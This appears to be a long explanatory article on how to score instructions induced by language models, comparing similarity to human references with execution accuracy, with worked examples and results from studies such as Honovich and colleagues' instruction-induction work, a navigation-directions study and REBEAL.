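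The results for single tasks are less certain because the experiments use only 25 questions per task to save money. On a sarcasm-recognition task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 10 of the 25 questions correctly with a rival prompting method (0.40 accuracy) and 19 with the induced instruction (0.76). That gap is probably real, but a single answer changes the accuracy by four percentage points.

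Accuracy can also be high even when the instruction helps little, because the model may do nearly as well without it. On a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4o answered 87.7% of the questions correctly with its induced instructions and 84.1% with only the short phrase, so the instructions added about 3.5 points.

The executor also affects these gains. GPT-4o gained 5.6 points when it followed instructions written by Gemini 2.0 Pro, more than it gained from its own. GPT-4o's instructions raised accuracy by 7.9 points for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and by 4.0 for the largest. Scores from different executors therefore aren't directly comparable. When Wang, An and colleagues switched to a cheaper OpenAI model than the one Zhou and colleagues had used, they had to rerun APE for a fair comparison.

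### The argument behind the score

To treat execution accuracy as a test of whether an instruction is correct, one has to accept several premises:

1. A correct instruction enables a capable follower to produce the right outputs.
2. A wrong instruction leads someone who follows it to wrong outputs.
3. The executor can do the task once it has a correct instruction.
4. The executor follows the instruction as written.
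5. The answer metric gives credit to right outputs and only to those.

Honovich and colleagues mainly argue that correct instructions should score high if the executor is powerful enough, and they list the need for such an executor as a limitation of the measure. If they are right, a low score is evidence against an instruction. But people who use the score usually want to infer that a high-scoring instruction is correct, and that inference fails if wrong instructions can score high too.

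There is some evidence that bad instructions score low on most of the 24 tasks. GPT-3's instructions were generally useless as descriptions, and they scored below 10% on 20 tasks, which suggests that InstructGPT could seldom guess the task from the input alone. A wrong instruction that is close to the right one is harder to catch, because it lowers the score only on inputs where the two give different answers. If four in five test nouns take a plain *-s*, an executor that followed "Add an s" exactly would score about 0.80.

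A false pass can therefore happen even when the executor follows the instruction exactly, if the two rules give different answers on too few of the test inputs. The second premise is then false for those inputs. A false pass can also happen when the executor ignores the wording and does the intended task anyway, which breaks the premise that it follows the instruction as written. A larger test set wouldn't help in that case, because the executor would keep giving the right answers.

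False failures can occur because the executor is too weak for the task or misreads a sentence that a person would understand. An instruction may also describe the task correctly but omit something the follower needs to know, such as whether to answer "same" or "identical", so that even a capable follower loses marks. The metric can also cause false failures if it is strict enough to reject good answers, or false successes if it is lenient enough to accept bad ones.

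Progress in AI has made it much safer to assume that the executor is capable. But a model that knows more can also more easily guess what a badly worded instruction was supposed to mean, so it may now be less safe to assume that the executor follows the instruction as written. An ideal executor for this test would be good at every task and would learn which one the author intended only from the instruction.

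## Where the two rankings disagree

If similarity to a human reference and success when followed measured the same thing, they would rank any group of models in the same order. Honovich and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2022, when they scored instructions written by eight models both ways. The models were four sizes of the original GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and DaVinci, from smallest to largest) and four versions of InstructGPT with the same names. All eight are far weaker than current models, so the results are more useful for comparing the two scores than for judging what models can do now.

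### Eight models in two orders

Both scores in the table are averages over the 24 tasks. The BERTScores are rescaled so that 0 is the similarity of two random sentences.

| Who wrote the instructions | BERTScore | Rank | Execution accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT DaVinci | 44.4 | 1 | 43.6 | 1 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 14.6 | 2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13.9 | 3 | 7.9 | 3 |
| InstructGPT Curie | 10.7 | 4 | 8.8 | 2 |
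| InstructGPT Ada | 5.9 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 4.1 | 6 | 3.2 | 8 |
| InstructGPT Babbage | −0.5 | 7 | 3.8 | 7 |
| GPT-3 Ada | −7.7 | 8 | 4.0 | 6 |
| People (control group) | 60.0 | | 66.4 | |

People score highest on both measures, and the largest InstructGPT leads the other models by a wide margin. The rankings differ among the remaining models. GPT-3 DaVinci is second among all the models by BERTScore but fourth by execution accuracy, and GPT-3 Ada moves from last to sixth.

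*Spearman's rank correlation* summarizes how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. Four models have the same rank on both scores and the other four differ by two places, so the squared differences add up to 16:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.81

*Kendall's rank correlation* counts pairs instead. Eight models make 28 pairs, and the two scores agree on which model is better in 22 of them:

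τ = (22 − 6) / 28 ≈ 0.57

These figures depend heavily on InstructGPT DaVinci. With all eight models, a random ordering would produce agreement this strong or stronger about 3% of the time. Without InstructGPT DaVinci, τ falls to 0.43, and a random ordering of the remaining seven would agree at least that well about 12% of the time.

All six disagreements fall within two groups of three models. BERTScore ranks GPT-3 DaVinci above GPT-3 Curie and GPT-3 Curie above InstructGPT Curie, while execution accuracy reverses that order. Execution accuracy also reverses BERTScore's order for GPT-3 Babbage, InstructGPT Babbage and GPT-3 Ada.

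Those reversals are too small to read much into. The seven weaker models all score between 3.2 and 8.8 on execution accuracy, and no reversed pair is more than 2.3 points apart. Because the scores are averages over 24 tasks, a 55-point difference on a single task could produce a gap of that size.

The reversals could still mislead a researcher who took the table at face value to judge whether OpenAI's extra training in following instructions helps a model write them. The original Curie and Babbage models score higher on BERTScore, but their InstructGPT versions score higher on execution accuracy. Honovich and colleagues sensibly conclude that the training made no significant difference below the largest size.

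### How far behind people the models are

The gap between models and people also differs in size between the two scores. GPT-3 DaVinci reaches 24% of the human BERTScore (14.6/60.0) but only 9.8% of human execution accuracy. InstructGPT DaVinci reaches 74% and 66%, respectively. Both models therefore look closer to people when scored on similarity, and this effect is far larger for GPT-3, the weaker model.

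One reason is that GPT-3's empty sentences are often worded like instructions, which inflates their BERTScore. But the percentages also depend on where each scale puts its zero. Without rescaling, GPT-3's percentage of human performance would be far higher. If the baseline were 0.83, a value typical of another encoder, the raw scores would be about 0.855 for GPT-3 and 0.932 for humans, or 92% of human performance.

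Zero on execution accuracy is easier to understand because it means no right answers, but it isn't quite the right baseline either. An executor can get some answers right with a useless instruction, so the natural baseline is its score with a meaningless one. If that score were 6.5, the same as GPT-3 DaVinci's, GPT-3's share of human performance would be zero and InstructGPT's would be about 62%, or (43.6 − 6.5)/(66.4 − 6.5). InstructGPT's share would change little, so the claim that it reaches roughly two-thirds of human performance is fairly robust on this measure. GPT-3's 9.8% is not robust and may reflect no ability to write instructions.

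### Which tasks split the scores

InstructGPT DaVinci reached at least 75% of the human BERTScore on 13 of the 24 tasks, and at least 75% of human execution accuracy on 12. These similar counts don't establish that the two scores agree on individual tasks, because the two sets could have as few as one task in common. Honovich and colleagues plot the results for each task as bars without printing the values, but they describe in the text where the scores diverge most.

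The clearest cases involve GPT-3. Its BERTScore is far below that of people on every task. Its execution accuracy is below 10% on 20 tasks but close to that of people on three: Formality, Cause Selection and Passivization. On these three tasks, GPT-3 compares better with people by execution accuracy than by BERTScore, which is the opposite of the pattern in the averages.

None of the three results shows that GPT-3 described the task. Honovich and colleagues attribute the Formality and Cause Selection results mainly to lenient metrics. On Formality, an executor can score points just by repeating its input. In Cause Selection, the answer is one of two sentences in the input, and the test set includes every pair in both orders, so an executor that always copied the first sentence would be right exactly half the time. In Passivization, GPT-3's unrelated sentences happened to prompt the executor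 to use the passive voice, and they scored higher than InstructGPT's instructions.

These three tasks may account for most of GPT-3's execution accuracy. Its average of 6.5 over 24 tasks totals 156 points, and if it averaged 40 on these three, they would contribute 120 of those points. Its rank among the weak models would then depend mostly on quirks of the executor and the answer metrics, which is another reason not to ask which score ranks those models correctly.

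Honovich and colleagues also read a small sample of InstructGPT's instructions, five for each of five tasks. All five were correct for First Letter and for German translation, four for Sentence Similarity, one for Antonyms and none for Passivization. Execution accuracy matches these judgments on First Letter and Sentence Similarity, where InstructGPT's score was high or close to the human score. The sample is much too small to show which of the two scores matches human judgment better overall.

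### Directions that people followed

Execution accuracy uses a model as a cheap substitute for people. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) used people, on a much larger scale than the hand checks above. They collected written directions for routes through buildings and showed them to 37 English speakers, who tried to follow them on a computer by moving between panoramic photographs. Three people tried each set of directions, for a total of 11,886 attempts.

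The directions came from several sources. Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop are neural networks trained on Room-to-Room, a collection of routes with human-written directions. Crafty is a program that fills in sentence templates using a list of the objects along the route. Zhao and colleagues also commissioned new directions from people, then made three damaged versions of each:

- *Direction swap* changes words such as "left" to "right" or "inside" to "outside".
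- *Entity swap* exchanges things mentioned in the text, such as the bedroom and the bathroom.
- *Phrase swap* deletes a part, repeats a part or shuffles the sentences, leaving the last one in place.

The similarity scores compare each text with the three Room-to-Room directions for the same route. SPICE, one of these scores, comes from image captioning and compares the objects, attributes and relations that two texts mention. The BERTScores are averages over the references and are almost certainly not rescaled. The table covers 340 new routes in buildings from the neural networks' training data.

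| Directions | Average words | Reached the goal | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 54 | 75.1% | 9.9 | 74.9 | 21.0 |
| Human, phrase swap | 52 | 62.6% | 9.8 | 74.8 | 20.1 |
| Human, direction swap | 55 | 58.9% | 8.2 | 74.7 | 19.4 |
| Human, entity swap | 55 | 51.3% | 8.4 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 47.7% | 24.5 | 79.5 | 20.2 |
| Crafty | 71 | 43.6% | 4.1 | 71.5 | 12.0 |
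| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 42.3% | 23.3 | 79.0 | 18.7 |

The human directions had a BLEU-4 score of 9.9 and took people to the goal 75.1% of the time. EnvDrop's directions scored 24.5 but took people to the goal only 47.7% of the time. Even human directions with the lefts and rights deliberately mixed up worked more often than EnvDrop's.

Across the seven rows, BLEU-4 and success rank 11 of the 21 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, a Kendall correlation of only 0.05. BERTScore does little better at 0.14. SPICE reaches 0.52, mainly because it ranks the undamaged human directions first.

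Eight of BLEU's ten disagreements are between one of the four human-written versions and one of the two neural networks. In all eight, BLEU scores the network higher, but people did better with the human text. One of BLEU's other two mistakes is a near-tie between Crafty and Speaker-Follower.

### Length, style and too few systems

Length could explain much of this. The new human directions average 54 words, while the networks, which learned from Room-to-Room, write 22 to 25. A 54-word text can match at most 25 words of a 25-word reference, so its single-word precision can't exceed 0.46, however good the directions are. Three references loosen that limit somewhat, but long texts are still at a disadvantage.

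Length may also affect success, since longer directions can mention more landmarks, but it isn't enough by itself. Crafty's directions are the longest and worked only 43.6% of the time, even though Crafty had the advantage of a correct list of objects.

The new directions also came from different annotators than the original Room-to-Room directions, and those annotators used a different tool. The networks imitate the style of the references, whereas the new annotators had no reason to. BLEU therefore partly measures whether a text matches the style of the Room-to-Room directions. Having people follow the original directions as well would have helped separate style from quality, but the published comparison of success rates doesn't include them.

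The damaged directions largely avoid these problems because they keep the original writer's style and stay about the same length. Among the four human-written versions, BERTScore and SPICE both rank the directions in the same order as people's success in following them, and BLEU gets only one pair wrong. This supports similarity scoring, but the differences in score are tiny compared with the damage. Swapping directions cut success by 16.2 percentage points and lowered BERTScore by 0.2. Swapping entities cut success by 23.8 points and lowered BERTScore by 0.9. When scores change this little, harmless differences in style can easily hide a serious error.

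Success isn't a perfect measure of the text either. Zhao and colleagues point out that people may still reach the goal with poor directions by trying harder. They therefore asked people to rate the mistakes in each text from 1 (too many to follow) to 5 (none). EnvDrop averaged 3.83 and the direction-swapped texts 3.67, although people reached the goal more often with the swapped texts. A short, vague text may contain few obvious mistakes and still be hard to follow.

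The correlations for whole systems are also very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues calculate them over nine systems, counting each neural network twice because they tested it on two sets of routes. The 90% confidence interval for BLEU-4's correlation with the success rate is −0.22 to 0.39, and BERTScore's is identical. These intervals rule out strong agreement but are compatible with a modest positive relationship, a modest negative one or none. Even SPICE, which Zhao and colleagues recommend for comparing systems, has an interval of −0.06 to 0.61. They base that recommendation more on its correlation with *SPL*, a measure of success that penalizes detours, where the interval is 0.44 to 0.78.

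### Ranking systems and ranking single instructions

A score can rank systems well even if it ranks individual texts poorly. *System-level* agreement means that the system with the higher average score also has the higher average success. *Instance-level* agreement means that, of two instructions, the higher-scoring one also works better. Averaging over hundreds of texts can remove random errors, but it can't remove a consistent bias toward one system's style.

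Zhao and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement. They also measured an equivalent of execution accuracy by giving the directions to trained navigation programs (*agents*) and scoring their performance with SPL. The table gives the 90% confidence interval for each score's Kendall correlation with people's success rate.

| Score | Nine systems | All 3,900 individual texts | The 2,200 texts written by neural networks |
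|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.22 to 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| SPICE | −0.06 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| BERTScore | −0.22 to 0.39 | 0.07 to 0.12 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| One agent | −0.22 to 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Three agents, averaged | −0.33 to 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.21 to 0.27 |

For individual texts, similarity scoring did best in the last column. On texts written by the neural networks, BERTScore predicted people's success about as well as one agent did, and only slightly worse than three. It predicted people's ratings better than the agents did, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.20 compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for one agent. BLEU was not useful for predicting either success or ratings.

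A correlation of 0.22 is still weak agreement. Ignoring ties, it means that BERTScore gives the better of two texts the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human results, because each text had only three readers. Easy routes may account for some of the agreement, since people probably describe them in similar words and find them easy to follow.

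BERTScore's correlation fell by about half when the human-written and template-based texts were included, while the agents' correlation barely changed. This fits the explanation that BERTScore is sensitive to style. The neural networks write in similar styles, so a difference in BERTScore between two of their texts is more likely to reflect content. When the texts come from several kinds of writer, differences in style also affect the score.

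The agents are also imprecise when ranking whole systems, with an interval as wide as BERTScore's. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of styles, because the agents were trained on Room-to-Room and several of the systems wrote quite differently. Style therefore remains a problem when a model follower replaces the reference, if the follower handles some styles better than others. The problem is probably smaller for current language models, which were trained on far more varied text than these agents.

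The comparison of eight models from 2022 is entirely at the system level. It gives some reason to trust either score to tell a capable model from an incapable one, but almost no information about whether the higher-scoring of two instructions for the same task is more likely to be right. Honovich and colleagues had 19,200 individual instructions to check this on, but they don't report how the scores relate across them.

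The results for directions don't settle the question for task instructions. Directions succeed if the person following them reaches one place, whereas "Write the plural form of the input word" has to work for every noun, including ones that nobody tested. The writer of the directions also knows the route, but a model that induces an instruction has to work out the task. People following directions can use the building to correct mistakes, for example by noticing that there is no door on the left, while an executor has only the input and whatever it can guess about the task.

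### Recovering a rule and predicting with it

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the same induced instructions for both similarity and success. Recent papers on instruction induction, such as *Strategy-Induct*, compare methods by how accurately models answer. The closest recent work is on *hypothesis generation*, in which a model reads data and proposes general statements that explain it.

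*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 194 datasets that grades hypotheses in two ways. *Practical utility*, which is similar to execution accuracy, measures how often a language model correctly predicts the outcome of a new case after reading the hypotheses. The *hypothesis discovery rate* measures how well the hypotheses recover the true ones, much as the grading in DiscoveryBench does. It compares content rather than wording, so it is closer to a judge's verdict than to BLEU.

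Liu and colleagues can measure recovery only on their synthetic datasets, because it requires a known answer. They choose a hidden rule, such as admitting students who have an A in mathematics, and generate data that follow it. They often embed the relevant facts in ordinary prose, so a model has to work out which features matter before it can find the rule.

The two measures can easily disagree on data like these. Suppose a college admits anyone who has an A in mathematics or a parent who went there. Half the applicants have the A, and 10% have such a parent, independently of their marks. A hypothesis that mentions only the A recovers one of the two reasons for admission, yet it predicts 95% of decisions correctly because it is wrong only for the 5% of applicants who have the parent but not the grade. If the benchmark then flips 10% of the outcomes at random, which is one of the ways Liu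 and colleagues make a dataset harder, even the complete rule will predict only about 90% correctly.

One of their published examples shows how a model's own knowledge could widen the gap. The task is to predict which party voters support from invented posts. The true features of a Democratic voter's post include opposing corporate tax cuts and criticizing conservative court decisions, but the generated hypothesis mentions universal healthcare and climate action instead. The hypothesis would recover little of the true rule, yet a language model given it could probably still predict many voters' parties using its existing knowledge of American politics.

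On the simplest synthetic datasets, the best model recovered 93.8% of the true hypotheses, but the best result fell to 38.8% as the difficulty increased. Nobody knows the full set of true hypotheses for the real datasets, which include hotel reviews, retweets and paper citations. Liu and colleagues therefore ranked the models on real data by how well their hypotheses predicted outcomes, and reported that Qwen's were the most effective. A ranking by recovery might be different.

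A useful predictor can be a false explanation. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, discuss the hypothesis that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker, which earlier methods found in speeches from the US Congress. The phrase is in fact associated with the majority party, and the effect reverses in sessions with a different majority. The hypothesis predicted party well on the available speeches because they came unevenly from periods of Republican and Democratic control.

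Sengupta and colleagues built a system that runs statistical tests on each hypothesis, controlling for other factors that could explain the result. Data scientists who reviewed the output judged fewer than 5% of its discoveries to be false, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. Its hypotheses also predicted better, by 7 to 17 percentage points on average. The new system therefore did better on both measures, even though many of the individual hypotheses selected by prediction alone were false. The navigation study showed the same difference between comparing systems and judging individual instances, although here the reviewers judged whether a claim was true, not how closely its wording matched a reference.

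*Searching for What Matters* (2026) builds this problem into its benchmark, OpenHypBench. The benchmark generates data from causal mechanisms that only the evaluator knows, and adds decoy variables that correlate with the real causes but have no direct effect on the outcome. For example, if a storm brings both wind and rain but only the rain slows traffic, wind speed still helps predict slow traffic. A hypothesis that wind slows traffic would do well on prediction but fail a comparison with the true mechanism.

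## What similarity scores get wrong

A similarity score rises with anything a candidate instruction shares with the human reference, including features unrelated to the task. Most instructions are short commands that mention an input, so even instructions for unrelated tasks will score as somewhat similar.

### Sentences that fit every task

When Honovich and colleagues asked GPT-3 to infer an instruction from five examples, it often answered "Write an output for every input", which they call an *empty instruction*. This answer is too general to identify any of the 24 tasks, but it has the right format, so it overlaps with the gold instructions and its BERTScore rises.

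Word-level F1 can score an empty instruction higher than a correct one. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The published instruction for Antonyms, "Write a word that means the opposite of the input word", has 11 words. The empty instruction has 6 and shares "write" and "input" with it, so its F1 is 4/17, or about 0.24. "Give an antonym" is correct but shares no words with the published instruction, so it scores 0.

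Baseline rescaling doesn't solve this problem for BERTScore, because it sets zero at the similarity of two random sentences from the web. Instructions for different tasks probably resemble each other more than random web sentences do, so an instruction could score well above zero without containing any information about the task. This may explain why GPT-3 averaged 14.6 even though Honovich and colleagues concluded from reading its output that it couldn't induce instructions at all.

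A more useful zero point for the similarity scale would be the score of an empty instruction, or the average score of gold instructions from the other 23 tasks. Both would be easy to calculate, but Honovich and colleagues report neither.

### One decisive word

Changing "plural" to "singular" barely lowers a similarity score, and controlled tests on other kinds of text show the same weakness. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept machine translations fixed and damaged the human references in seven ways. Native speakers who checked a sample preferred the undamaged reference 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties. The table shows how five kinds of damage changed BERTScore, averaged over translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean.

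| Damage to the reference | Average fall in BERTScore | Cases where the damaged reference scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in 30% to 90% of the text | 0.094 | 0% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring sentence | 0.066 | 4% |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0.023 | 0% |
| Meaning reversed by adding or removing a negation | 0.011 | 5% |
| Names swapped for other names | −0.037 | 95% |

These results also apply to damaged candidates because BERTScore's F1 is symmetric. Swapping the candidate and the reference swaps precision and recall, which leaves F1 the same.

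Reversing the meaning lowered BERTScore about a ninth as much as adding typos did, though the typos left the meaning intact. The typos changed far more of the text than a negation, which usually takes only a word or two. BERTScore thus depends mostly on how much of the text changed and little on how important the change is.

The result for swapped names deserves little weight for now, although it looks even worse. On the same texts, a score based on shared characters rose by 43 points on a 100-point scale. Replacing names in a reference should reduce its overlap with the translation, so these references probably changed in some other way as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the swaps and may have reworded the rest of the sentence. It also wrote the negations, but for those the character-based score fell by about 5 points, as expected.

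Similarity scores can also miss differences between numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.97 between two sentences that give revenue increases of 2% and 20%. When compared with "Revenue increased by 4%", a version with 40% scored 0.976, while one with 3.56% scored only 0.964. The paper's explanation is that the encoder splits "3.56" into several tokens, while "4" and "40" are single tokens that look alike. An instruction to shift each letter by 3 places would likewise score high against one to shift each by 13, although the two describe different ciphers.

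In rare cases, a wrong number even raises the score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes an automated search for harmful edits that BERTScore doesn't penalize. In one sentence, changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%. The search was designed to find such failures, so this example doesn't show how common they are.

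Antonyms are difficult for a different reason. Encoders learn from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translations of emotional text, translations with one error that seriously distorted the sentiment still averaged 0.85 on BERTScore. On all three scores in the title, translations with one critical error averaged within 3 points of those with one harmless error.

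### A small penalty that other differences can hide

BERTScore does respond to these errors, often better than the alternatives. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) cites an earlier comparison on DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors, in which BERTScore was the most sensitive of the tested scores to both negations and antonyms. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared BERTScore with an encoder that turns each sentence into a single vector. BERTScore was better at separating real paraphrases from near-copies with a different meaning, and the paper suggests that BERTScore's strength is detecting changes of one or two words.

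The score also usually changes in the right direction. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the reference with the reversed meaning outscored the original in only 5% of cases. The penalty is consistent but small, so a similarity score can rank two instructions correctly if they differ only in the decisive word. If they also differ in style or length, those differences can easily outweigh the penalty for the error, as they did with the altered navigation directions.

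Huang and colleagues tested whether BERTScore gives higher scores to smaller changes in a number. When they changed a number in a sentence by random amounts, BERTScore ranked the closest version above the most distant one 92% of the time. With finer edits, such as an extra decimal place or a different last digit, that fell to 83%. When they compared changes made to two different sentences, BERTScore gave the smaller change the higher score only 67% of the time with random changes and 48% with finer ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

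The second test is somewhat unfair because it ranks changes by their absolute size, so a change from $1,000 to $1,100 counts as bigger than one from $2 to $20. The size of a numerical error also matters less for instructions, since a cipher that shifts letters by 4 places is just as wrong as one that shifts them by 13 if the right number is 3. The finding that surrounding words affect the penalty for a wrong number still applies to instructions, and it makes scores for differently worded instructions hard to compare.

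BERTScore can do much better when more than one word changes. In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025), a model reads a program and describes what the program should do for its user, a task similar to instruction induction. To choose a score, the study compared 20 pairs of paraphrased descriptions with 20 pairs that differed in meaning. BLEU averaged 65 for the paraphrases and 56 for the pairs that differed in meaning, and ROUGE averaged 55 and 50. BERTScore with the BERT-base encoder separated the two groups far more clearly, averaging 85 and 60.

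The study is less positive about two larger encoders, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, because they scored pairs with different meanings at 81 and 84. Those scores alone don't justify rejecting them. If the scores are raw, as they appear to be, 81 is roughly what RoBERTa-large gives two unrelated sentences. The encoders should be judged by how far above that level they score paraphrases.

Training a score on the errors it misses could help it detect them. The study of negation trained an existing learned score, BLEURT, on sentences and their negated versions. The resulting score, NegBLEURT, was more sensitive to DEMETR's negations and antonyms than every other score tested, although most of its training examples were simple negated verbs. A similar training set for instructions could pair "first" with "second" and "larger" with "smaller".

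### Too wide or too narrow

An instruction can also name the right subject but ask for too much or too little. Wang and colleagues encountered this in FLIP, their method of grading a chatbot's answer by inferring an instruction from the answer and comparing it with the user's actual instruction. The table shows how often each way they tried of comparing the two instructions picked the best of four answers, averaged over four small Qwen3 models that inferred the instructions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

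| How FLIP compared the instructions | Best answer picked |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 31.8% |
| One RoBERTa-large vector per instruction | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 27.3% |
| The model that inferred the instruction, as judge | 21.0% |

Surprisingly, the crudest score came first. After reading examples, Wang and colleagues hypothesized that BERTScore gives too high a score to instructions that are related but differ in scope, such as a request for three causes of the French Revolution and a request for a general account that concentrates on why it happened. They also suggested that exact matching suits short texts and makes it harder to miss a changed name, such as Los Angeles for New York City. They didn't test these explanations separately.

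Word-level F1 does penalize a difference in scope, but it also penalizes sound paraphrases. Suppose the original instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the inferred one is "Give an overview of the causes of the French Revolution". FLIP ignores articles, which leaves 6 words in the original instruction and 7 in the overview instruction. They share 4, so F1 is 8/13, or 0.62. "Name three reasons for the French Revolution" has the right scope but shares only 3 of its 6 words with the original, so it scores 0.50, below the overview instruction, which has the wrong scope.

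The lead over BERTScore is also small. At 37% accuracy on the benchmark's 1,313 questions, the standard error with a single Qwen3 model is about 1.3 percentage points, the same as the gap between the two averages. The comparison is more precise than this standard error suggests because both scores use the same questions, but BERTScore was still slightly ahead with one of the four Qwen3 models.

The judges' results may partly reflect the grading rules, because Wang and colleagues counted ties as wrong. A model that rates similarity from 0 to 1 can easily give two answers the same round number. This could help explain why the smallest model scored only 12.8%, far below chance, when judging its own inferences.

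All these figures measure how well FLIP ranks answers to users' questions. They are only indirect evidence about scoring induced instructions, because a comparison can identify the best answer without correctly showing whether two instructions mean the same thing.

Scope errors can be harder to see when the instruction lists categories. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) worked with *continuous prompts*, which are lists of numbers, unreadable to people, that are trained to make a model do a task. Their method, InSPEcT, inserts a prompt's internal representations into a second run of the model, after several written task descriptions. The model then continues with its own description.

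One of InSPEcT's measures, *class rate*, is the share of the task's labels that occur in the description. For a news dataset with four topics, InSPEcT produced "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics", which scores 100% although the dataset has no politics category. For movie reviews that are either positive or negative, one description was "positive, negative or neutral". Someone who followed it might label some reviews neutral, and all of those labels would be wrong.

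Ramati and colleagues list both descriptions as accurate. That is reasonable for learning roughly what a prompt encodes, but too generous for an instruction somebody has to follow. ROUGE-1 recall does not penalize the extra category either, because adding a word to a candidate can never lower recall.

### Correct instructions with low scores

Similarity scoring can mark a correct instruction as a failure. The simplest case is a paraphrase of the reference, such as "Give an antonym". A correct instruction can also state a different rule from the reference or give more detail.

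The published instruction for the Difference task is "Subtract the second number from the first", but Honovich and colleagues built the data with a different rule, always subtracting the smaller number from the bigger one. "Subtract the smaller number from the bigger number" is therefore right for every input in the dataset, while the published instruction would be wrong for any input where the smaller number comes first. Yet the word-level F1 between these two instructions is only 0.67, while "Subtract the first number from the second", which reverses the published instruction, scores 1.00 against it.

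A rule like "Add an s" deserves a low score because it can fit the five demonstrations but not all the task's inputs. A similarity score can't distinguish it from a rule that fits every input, because the score is calculated without the inputs. In FLIP, Wang and colleagues found no answer that fitted several distinct instructions, which they attribute to the detail in longer answers. But induced instructions often have to explain single-word outputs, which many more rules could produce.

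Extra detail lowers precision, even when it is useful. The instruction "Write the plural form of the input word, using irregular forms such as mice where English has them" contains every word of the gold instruction "Write the plural form of the input word", so its recall is 1. But only 8 of its 18 words match, so its F1 is 0.62. The instruction to write the singular gets 0.88. In REBEAL, too, adding a whole sentence lowered BERTScore about twice as much as reversing the meaning did.

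Scoring by recall alone would not penalize this addition or a false one, so a person or a capable model has to read what was added.

### When the reference isn't the only right answer

Gold instructions can be incomplete or not the best available. In translation, human references have become less reliable as a standard. Kim and colleagues looked at WMT, an annual translation competition in which experts also mark errors in the human references. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it ranked first in none of three. The gold instructions for the 24 tasks are simpler and somebody checked each one, so errors in them should be much rarer.

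The problem is more serious when several answers are reasonable. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts of a case without its conclusion and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Server errors and incomplete logs, for example, might point to a memory leak or to processes blocking each other. The 988 cases come from research papers, accident reports and similar documents, and the reference is the hypothesis in the original document.

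Zhong and colleagues argue that scoring hypotheses by their match to this reference would underrate plausible ones that it doesn't contain. Their evaluation method, HypoEval, therefore treats the reference as another candidate rather than the only right answer, and includes it anonymously, as if another model had written it. A judge model compares two sets of hypotheses for the same case on qualities such as support from the facts and usefulness for further investigation. It judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking.

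The human reference came fourth among 16 competitors, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.4. Its rank ranged from second in safety investigations to ninth in social science. Under similarity scoring, no model could have beaten the reference, and the top three would have lost marks wherever they differed from it.

This ranking doesn't show that the models' hypotheses were more often true, because the judge assessed how well they fitted the available facts, and a false hypothesis can fit those facts well. The reference came from people who had finished the investigation, so it may well have been closer to the truth than the hypotheses ranked above it.

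Induced instructions usually leave less room for disagreement, because someone chose the task and the data follow from it. For "Write the plural", HypoEval's approach would mainly keep unusual wording from being marked down. It matters more when the examples leave the task ambiguous, or when nobody knows the rule behind the data.

### Adding references and removing function words

Using several references per task reduces false failures by covering more wordings. Ramati and colleagues got 8 to 10 references per task with little work by writing one description and asking ChatGPT to paraphrase it. Like Honovich and colleagues, they kept the highest score. But paraphrases of one description tend to state the same rule in the same amount of detail, so they help less with correct instructions that take a different approach. References from people who worked out the task independently should cover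 more of these.

Similarity scores also give too much weight to function words, such as "the" and "of". *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) tested image captions without the word "a". BLEU fell by 53.8% and BERTScore by 12.9%. The drops were large because "a" is so common, even though losing "people" would harm the meaning far more.

Ramati and colleagues removed function words from both texts before calculating ROUGE-1, so that descriptions that copied the format of the references but missed the task wouldn't get misleadingly high scores. GPT-3's empty instructions posed the same problem.

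Removing function words can make that problem worse by raising the score of an instruction that doesn't describe the task. "Write an output for every input" matches 2 of the 11 words in the Antonyms instruction, a recall of 18%. Without function words, the Antonyms instruction becomes "write word means opposite input word". The matches are still "write" and "input", but recall rises to 33%. Ordinary verbs and nouns like these are common in instructions, and a general list of function words doesn't contain them.

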